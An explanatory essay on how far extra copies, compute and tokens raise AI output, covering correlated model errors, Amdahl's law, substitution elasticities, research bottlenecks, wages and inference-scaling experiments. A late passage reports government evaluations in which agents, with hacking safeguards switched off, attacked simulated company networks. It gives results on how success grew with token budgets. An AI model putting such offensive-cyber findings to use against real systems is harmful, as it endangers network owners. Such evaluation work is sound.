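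Such a company could afford to give an AI engineer several doctorates' worth of knowledge and familiarity with all of the company's software, because the cost would be spread over thousands of copies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel suggests that copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to its code, while a central version absorbed what all of them learned. He thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on inference for the central version, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

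The first part of this, the train-once-deploy-many argument, is the strongest because it depends only on cheap copying. The rest assumes that thousands of copies can work well together as an organization, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Recent experiments have measured how often copies of one model make the same mistakes. For *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer which of two hint conventions each player was using. When the models had some evidence, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. If the errors of three copies were independent, all three would be wrong together about 0.15% of the time. They were all wrong 9% of the time, so three copies were worth only about 1.1 independent observers. Letting the copies think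 with 13 times as many tokens did not help. A mix of four Claude models was worth about 1.5 independent observers.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found the same pattern in pairs of agents running on one model. Both agents failed together on 36.3% of assignments, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Buying models from different companies may not help much either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

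Some of this overlap comes from hard questions, which everyone tends to miss, rather than from copying. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimated agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Beaumaster and Schrater found that difficulty explained most of the shared errors in their experiment, although copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy predicted. People also failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, so a human team is a less demanding standard than three independent observers.

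Even a moderate correlation between agents' errors reduces the benefit of averaging many answers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a standard model in which the errors of any two agents have the same correlation, ρ. In that model, the average of *n* answers is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, averaging answers from a thousand copies is about as accurate as averaging two independent answers.

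Shared errors do not harm every kind of work. Suppose two copies are each right 80% of the time. If only one has to be right, the job fails 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when their errors are fully shared. If both have to be right, the job fails 36% of the time with independent errors but still only 20% with shared errors, so sharing errors helps. Assuming that output is proportional to the number of copies is therefore reasonable for separate tasks, such as writing a thousand unrelated letters, but poor when the extra copies are there to catch mistakes.

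### Merging experience and the size of firms

Patel's central executive would learn from all its copies through written summaries, exchanges of the models' internal representations or direct changes to the weights. Companies can already collect summaries, but they do not yet routinely update a model's weights with what its copies learn at work. One difficulty is forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

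Researchers have made progress on forgetting in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested methods for updating models as Bosch introduced 25 product configurations over five years. Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. However, these were not language models, and learning from a sequence of products is easier than combining the experience of thousands of agents. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls severe forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has cofounded a company to build agents that learn continually.

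Patel also expects automated firms to be much larger than today's. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that companies exist because finding, hiring and contracting with outsiders for every task is expensive. If copies can coordinate very cheaply inside a company, the company should do more of its work itself. But *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that AI agents can also search for suppliers, negotiate and monitor contracts, which makes buying from outsiders cheaper too. Coase's argument alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

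There are other reasons to expect larger firms. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can record know-how that used to exist only in the heads of local staff, so headquarters can use it. According to *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, earlier information technology benefited larger firms more because they could replicate their processes across many sites. This supports Patel's prediction better than Coase's theory does, since the gain came from copying.

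However large the firm becomes, it still needs customers to show whether its plans are good. Patel accepts this, following the writer Gwern Branwen, and expects profits and losses to remain the outside test of a company's internal planning. The test matters more when copies of one executive make all the decisions, because they are likely to share the same misjudgments. Patel also sees a new problem for shareholders, who would know no more about the company than they do now, while the AI running it would know almost everything.

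### Where plentiful expertise is worth most

Extra copies also need valuable work to do. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this work as questions spread along a line from 0 to 1. Only the answer at the midpoint is known, and questions get harder with distance from it. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer. Their answer at distance *d* is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, so they cannot help at distance *q* or beyond. Geniuses can work out any answer, but the effort grows with distance, so their answer is worth 1 − η*d*², where η measures how much effort new knowledge takes.

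For example, when *q* = 0.3 and η = 2, a genius adds 0.31 to what a routine worker would achieve at distance 0.1, 0.82 at distance 0.3 and 0.50 at distance 0.5. Scarce geniuses should therefore go first to the edge of routine knowledge, where routine workers fail but the effort is still moderate. In a hospital, this might mean unusual cases rather than common illnesses or the hardest unsolved problems in medicine. If creating new knowledge takes enough effort, with η above 1/(2*q*²), geniuses should go first to problems somewhat inside the edge.

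The model then adds an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are at most as efficient as human ones. At first, routine workers keep answering the same questions. AI takes the moderately hard ones and many that nobody answered before, and human geniuses move to the hardest, where their advantage is greatest. Once managers can reassign everything, AI displaces routine workers completely if its cost parameter is below 1/*q*², which is about 11 in the example. An AI five times less efficient than a human genius could still meet this condition. But the model leaves out wages and the price of inference. AI adds almost nothing over routine workers on questions close to the known answer, so routine workers could keep the easiest questions if they were cheaper.

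The example also shows where extra copies stop helping. Routine workers alone produce a total value of 0.30. Unlimited AI with a cost parameter of 3 raises this to 0.75, even without human geniuses. At that point every question has an answer, so further copies add nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has no such ceiling, because it assumes there is always more work of the same value.

In a comment on *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) assumes that entrepreneurs can create new work for AI at a cost. The cost comes from specifying the task, supplying the data and checking the result. If it is less than the AI's work is worth, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until computing is scarce again, and extra copies remain valuable. If it is more, the supply of tasks stops growing and the surplus copies go unused.

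## Economic theory: what limits the gain when other inputs cannot be copied

Extra copies also add little when a job has to wait for something that nobody can copy, such as a manager's decision or a three-month drug trial. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI does nine hours of the work 100 times faster. Those nine hours shrink to about five minutes, but the remaining hour doesn't change, so the whole project goes about 9.2 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster.

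### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to hardware design. If writing the design code takes 20% of a project, an AI that writes it 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235, and no AI could do better than 1.25 by speeding up that stage alone. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement, and an AI that also helps with testing and debugging would raise *p*.

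*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats AI agents as the processors, and the parts of a task that are new and need human thought as the work that doesn't speed up. It contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which fixes the working time instead of the job. Someone who still works ten hours can do the human part in one and leave the AI running for the other nine, in which it can do what used to take 900 hours. A lawyer could then search 100 times as many documents for one case. But if every case needs an hour of the lawyer's own time, the lawyer can't finish more than ten cases in a ten-hour day.

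### How easily AI can replace other inputs

Firms can usually replace some of one input with another, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do so. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use about σ% more of it for each hour of human work. At σ = 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work.

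A production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) turns this into a formula for output. Let *A* be the amount of AI work, *H* the amount of everything AI cannot supply, and *a* the weight on AI work:

*Y* = [*a* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *H*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, this simplifies to *Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*H*), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. If *H* stays at 1 and *A* rises from 1 to 1,000, output rises from 1 to 1.998. A thousand times as much AI work roughly doubles output. Other elasticities give very different answers:

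| σ | Output with 1,000 times the AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.61 | 2.9× | 3× |
| 0.7 | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.833 | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330× | no limit |

Economists who study AI have used or estimated values across this whole range.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford chose a value near the bottom. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of essential tasks with σ = 0.3 between them. Each task is a weak link, so infinite output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If tasks that account for a share *s* of gross domestic product (GDP) become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

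(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, but would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

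These examples keep the set of automated tasks fixed, but in the full model it grows. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth if it had automated no further tasks after 1950. The gain came from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. New ideas speed up automation, and automation helps produce new ideas, so growth accelerates.

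How fast growth accelerates depends on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

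The historical estimates are less reliable than the theory. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but halving the tool's answers lowers that minimum to 0.1.

Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI can do the vast majority of such tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of his talks, predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past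 each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links.

### Tasks that must all succeed

Some products fail if a single part fails. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a product's value as the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of success, the product works about 60% of the time. Making nine of the steps perfect raises that to 95%, and any further improvement has to come from the tenth. Running more copies of an AI that is unreliable at one step produces more failures along with more successes.

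In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automation also lets workers concentrate on the remaining tasks. In an invented example, a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is proportional to the product of the five qualities. If a machine takes over one task, the worker has 2.5 hours for each of the others instead of two. Each of those four improves by a quarter, so the product of their qualities rises 2.4-fold. The firm therefore gains even if the machine does its task only 41% as well as the worker did. For the firm to gain from automating a second task, the machine has to reach about 53% of the worker's original quality, because the worker now does the remaining tasks better.

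A firm therefore cannot judge the value of automating a task by looking at that task alone. It may have to automate several at once to profit. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that the usual indices of how exposed jobs are to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

### A thousand researchers, or one who works a thousand times faster

Research has a further limit, because two teams that make the same discovery have made only one discovery. Many models of AI research start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains:

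rate of progress = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work and coordination problems, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect.

According to the equation, *N* times as many researchers make progress *N*^λ times as fast. A researcher who works *s* times faster has no extra colleagues to duplicate, and gets through *s* years of work in one year. If experiments and everything else speed up too, *N* researchers working at speed *s* make progress at a rate proportional to

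*s* × *N*^λ

With λ = 0.5, a thousand researchers working in parallel count for about 32, while one researcher working a thousand times faster counts for a thousand. With λ = 0.7, the thousand parallel researchers count for about 126.

The value of λ is uncertain, and it probably changes with the size of the group. With λ = 0.4, one person working at 16 times normal speed would match a thousand ordinary researchers, which is hard to believe. The same λ implies that a hundred people working at 2.5 times normal speed would match a thousand, which is much more plausible.

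This affects how a company should run its chips. On the rack described earlier, 870 copies writing 770 tokens per second produce about as much text in total as 4,000 copies writing 170 tokens per second. With λ = 0.5, the 870 faster copies would make research progress about twice as quickly as the 4,000 slower ones.

Even *N*^λ may overstate the gain from very large groups, because it has no upper limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI gives the example that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people and machines can use at the same time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology",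 such as simulators that test many designs at once or software that coordinates teams of agents.

Progress after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the amount of research effort, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, partly because they can share code and experiment logs directly. That could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. One could give increasing numbers of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and see when adding more stops helping.

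### Does computing for experiments limit AI research?

The input most likely to hold back AI research is computing power for experiments. To test a new training method, researchers have to train models with it, and a company's chips can run only a limited number of these tests. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organization Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies who think 30 times faster, which would multiply research labor by 900. The researchers thought computing power for experiments would probably still hold back progress.

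How much AI labor would speed up research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor. If σ is below 1, unlimited AI labor on a fixed number of chips can speed up research only so far. Epoch AI has pointed to a value of 0.7, which comes from a study of US manufacturing. If the two inputs start with equal weight, research could then become at most five times faster. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that computing would not be a serious bottleneck. His worked example uses 0.833, which raises the limit to 32 times.

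Manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, and it is risky to apply the formula so far from present conditions. For example, a mathematician who had only an abacus could have used the same formula to conclude that no computer, however powerful, would speed up research more than fivefold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more computing per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. This estimate implies that research labor can easily replace computing.

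But models grew over the same period. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model, each one became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. In theory, the elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

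We cannot tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That implies the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. The fraction itself is also disputed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. They call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

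The gain depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change whether research can keep accelerating. The advantage would have to keep growing, for example because AI became steadily better at designing small tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that such tests may reveal little about much larger ones.

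*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects to using CES at all, because CES describes how inputs combine at one moment, while the dispute is about a process whose results affect its later progress. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But this may not help if companies also use those algorithms to build larger models, because useful experiments then have to be larger too.

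Experiments on research teams would be more informative than further arguments about the formula. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets. It also shows that the gain depends on computing's weight in the formula as well as on the elasticity. Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, doubling research labor raises research effort by only 26% if computing has two thirds of the weight.

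### Automating the bottlenecks

People who expect fast growth usually accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt they will last. When AI takes over some tasks, workers can move to the remaining ones, and AI may later learn to do those too.

The gain from AI is much larger if displaced workers move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite productivity assumes that everyone stays in their old job. Suppose people initially do every task in an economy, all tasks are equally important, and AI then provides an unlimited amount of some of them. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the exponent in the formula rises from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

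| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers stay | σ = 0.61, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 2.7× | 3× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 2.7× | 27× | 37× | 370× |
| 99% | 7.2× | 720× | 1,300× | 130,000× |

In the example where AI takes over a third of GDP, moving the displaced workers to other work would raise the gain from 19% to about 48%. In practice, many of them would be worse at the new work, at least for some years.

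The elasticity of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation. In GATE, growing computing power lets AI do more tasks, the resulting output pays for more computing, and adjustment costs slow that investment. Tasks are weak links in GATE too, but they constrain output less than in Jones and Tonetti's model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that GATE allows values up to 0.83, and that other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67.

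The table's limits assume unlimited AI work, which no real data center can supply. Tadepalli applies the same kind of model to AI research and shows that automating more tasks is not enough to keep progress accelerating. If AI supplies nine times as much research labor as the human staff, the total cannot exceed ten times the original, even if AI can do every task, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Without more chips or people, progress can keep accelerating only if AI learns new tasks quickly and the computing power needed to run it also falls quickly.

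In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. In 80% of cases, the cost of running AI was a tighter limit than the range of tasks it could do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, though it appears to be rising.

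Bottlenecks also explain why an acceleration might stop partway. Suppose the computation needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process uses almost no computation, improving it further saves almost nothing. AI would have to start improving the other process for rapid progress to continue. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed by using the rest.

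Chan and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that sufficiently fast automation could overcome the limits imposed by tasks that are hard to automate, but say nobody knows which tasks those will be. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often named research taste as one. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle mainly to tell good ones from bad.

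Time is harder to automate. Training a leading model can take three months or more, regardless of how many AI copies are available to study the result. Ord shows that progress cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the time needed to build each generation of AI shrinks toward zero, though it could still become extremely fast. Genewein and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect, and none of the limits above implies that their effect would be negligible.

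### Wages and profits

The same formulas also show who gains from cheap AI work. In the CES example with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, people and AI each start with half of all income. After a thousandfold increase in AI work, output has doubled, wages have quadrupled and people receive 99.9% of income. AI work is now so plentiful that an additional unit adds almost nothing to output, while human work remains scarce. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

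The outcome changes once AI can also do the remaining tasks. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can perform all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. Some of this work, which Restrepo calls bottleneck work, is essential for continued growth, and the economy eventually automates all of it. The rest is supplementary, and people may keep doing some of it indefinitely because, as Fortune (2026) explains, it isn't important enough to justify the computing power.

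In Restrepo's production function, a certain amount of computing can replace each unit of human work, and wages converge to the value of that computing. If an AI needs $3 of computing to do an hour of bookkeeping, no employer will pay a bookkeeper much more than $3 an hour. The wage can still be high if chips are very valuable in other uses, because replacing the bookkeeper is then expensive.

Workers' share of total income falls toward zero in any case. Suppose people and computing each produce goods worth $100. If computing expands a hundredfold and each unit of work and computing keeps its value, wages do not fall, but workers' share drops from 50% to about 1%. In a published discussion, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this as economic growth separating from human labor. Households that own no chips or shares would gain little from that growth unless governments redistributed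 some of the income.

Profits depend on competition as well as scarcity. The fixed cost of training favors large sellers. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 to run for each million tokens. A developer that sells 10 quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million, while a rival with the same training and running costs but a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $11. The larger developer can make a profit at prices that would cause its rival to lose money.

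This advantage lasts only as long as rivals have to spend as much to catch up. If several developers can offer similar models, competition pushes prices down toward the cost of running them, and more of the profit goes to whoever controls the chips. Whitfill and Wu note that the chip market is not competitive because NVIDIA has a huge share of it.

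## Controlled experiments: more attempts and longer thinking from the same model

The arguments about growth and bottlenecks all depend on how much more a model can do with more computing power. Experimenters can measure this directly for single tasks by keeping the model's weights fixed and varying the amount of inference.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use extra tokens in series or in parallel. In serial scaling, one copy works longer on a single attempt, reasoning through more steps and fixing its mistakes. In parallel scaling, the operator runs several independent attempts at the same problem and picks one answer.

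Parallel attempts finish much sooner than one long attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. At 40 tokens per second, one attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 42 minutes, while ten attempts of 10,000 tokens running in parallel all finish in about four minutes. Parallel attempts are also cheap to serve, because they share a prompt and the chips can batch them.

Serial work usually achieves more per token than parallel work, because later steps can build on earlier ones. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with a majority vote among parallel attempts, using a model with 32 billion weights on mathematics problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but the majority vote could reach it 1.6 times faster. *UniT* (2026) found the same trade-off in a model that makes images.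 Repeatedly refining one image improved the results more per image generated than choosing the best of several independent images, but it took longer.

For agents that work with tools, the choice also depends on how long a job takes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens. TerminalBench consists of jobs done by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

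| Benchmark | Total tokens per problem | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in at least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 63% | 65% |

Ten short attempts did best on tests where the model just answers a question. HealthBench grades on a scale, so a problem counts as solved if its score is above the median. On the other three tests, splitting the budget helped little, and only when the budget was large. On SWE-Bench Pro, one long attempt was better when the total budget was below about 23 million tokens, presumably because a tenth of the budget was too little to finish a repair. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with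 ten short attempts than with one long one.

### Coverage

The last column of the table measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Researchers also call it pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore

coverage = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

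A problem with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts.

The average success rate isn't enough to predict coverage. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt reaches 87% coverage after 100 attempts. A model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others also averages 2%, but its coverage stays at 2% however many attempts it makes.

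Problems on real tests vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a test has five equal-sized groups of problems, and the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 50% in the easiest group, then 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005% in the progressively harder groups.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 percentage points, because the model can then solve one more group of problems. Many measured curves have roughly this shape. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computing.

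Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the first systematic measurements of this. They ran small open models up to 10,000 times on each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They also let a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, try up to 250 times to repair each of a set of faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. Most of the curves fitted the formula

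coverage ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that differ between models and tasks. But all eight models in another family, Pythia, failed every one of the same programming problems even after 10,000 attempts. Repetition can only find answers that a model has some realistic chance of producing.

Snell and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the benefit of extra computing depends on how a model uses it. They tested two methods. In one, a second model graded each reasoning step to steer the search toward promising ones. In the other, the model adapted its answers to the problem as it went. The better method depended on the problem's difficulty, so they chose a method for each problem, which was more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and keeping the best. With the same total computing, a small model could also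 beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

### Why the checker matters

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's attempts is correct. A user still has to identify a correct attempt, which is easy with a perfect checker but surprisingly hard with a slightly faulty one.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. On the problem with a 2% chance of success per attempt, 10,000 attempts would produce 200 right answers, which all pass, and 9,800 wrong ones, of which 98 pass. About a third of the accepted answers would then be wrong. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many of both, so that share would stay the same. The checker is less reliable on harder problems, which are also the ones that need more attempts. With a 20% chance per attempt, only 4% of the accepted answers are wrong,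 but with a 0.2% chance, 83% are.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when tests let some wrong answers pass, accuracy has a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. On two sets of programming exercises with incomplete tests, weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often less than ten.

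Mathematics has a similar problem, since a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with grading by hand and found a gap between the two that persisted no matter how many answers the model produced. Right answers reached by faulty reasoning were more common on harder problems.

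Without a checker, a user can take the most common answer or ask a model to judge. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. When Brown and colleagues increased the attempts on mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer without a checker rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

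In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing among three programs that a model had written for the same problem. Choosing by running the programs on the examples in the problem statement gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. When the same model read the programs and picked one, only 376 were correct. In many of the failures, the model didn't return a usable choice. Submitting the first program in those cases recovered 61 of the failures at no extra cost, but running the examples was still more accurate and cheaper.

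### The usual shape of the curve

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests how well models can break into computer systems. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), it gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This is the usual pattern, and it means large gains require far more tokens. If each doubling adds three points, raising the success rate from 40% to 70% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens.

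However, the starting point can be very cheap. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

On one test in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, eighteen months of better models improved results far more than ten times the tokens did. The test used a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

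Scale looks more valuable in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need for the task. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that, at the smaller budget, new models double the length every 4.7 months. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold increase as using twenty times the tokens.

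But older models could not have used those tokens as well. AISI found that the trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a starker example. The two Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. (AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.)

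*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of laying out electronic circuits, shows a similar difference between models available at the same time. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 0.48 with 35 million. The GPT agents put more effort into larger circuits. The weaker agents used much of their budget on small circuits, so they had less left to check and correct the large ones.

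### Where the curves flatten

On some benchmarks, extra tokens soon stop helping much. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, from 16 to 30 million tokens, and gained only 0.3 points. The models had usually stopped producing new answers before they ran out of tokens. When agents got no feedback on their answers to SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

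An agent that goes wrong early can also waste all the tokens it uses afterwards. AISI and the security company Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the token limit rose, this cost per success first fell, because more runs could finish, and then rose, because the extra tokens mostly prolonged failed runs.

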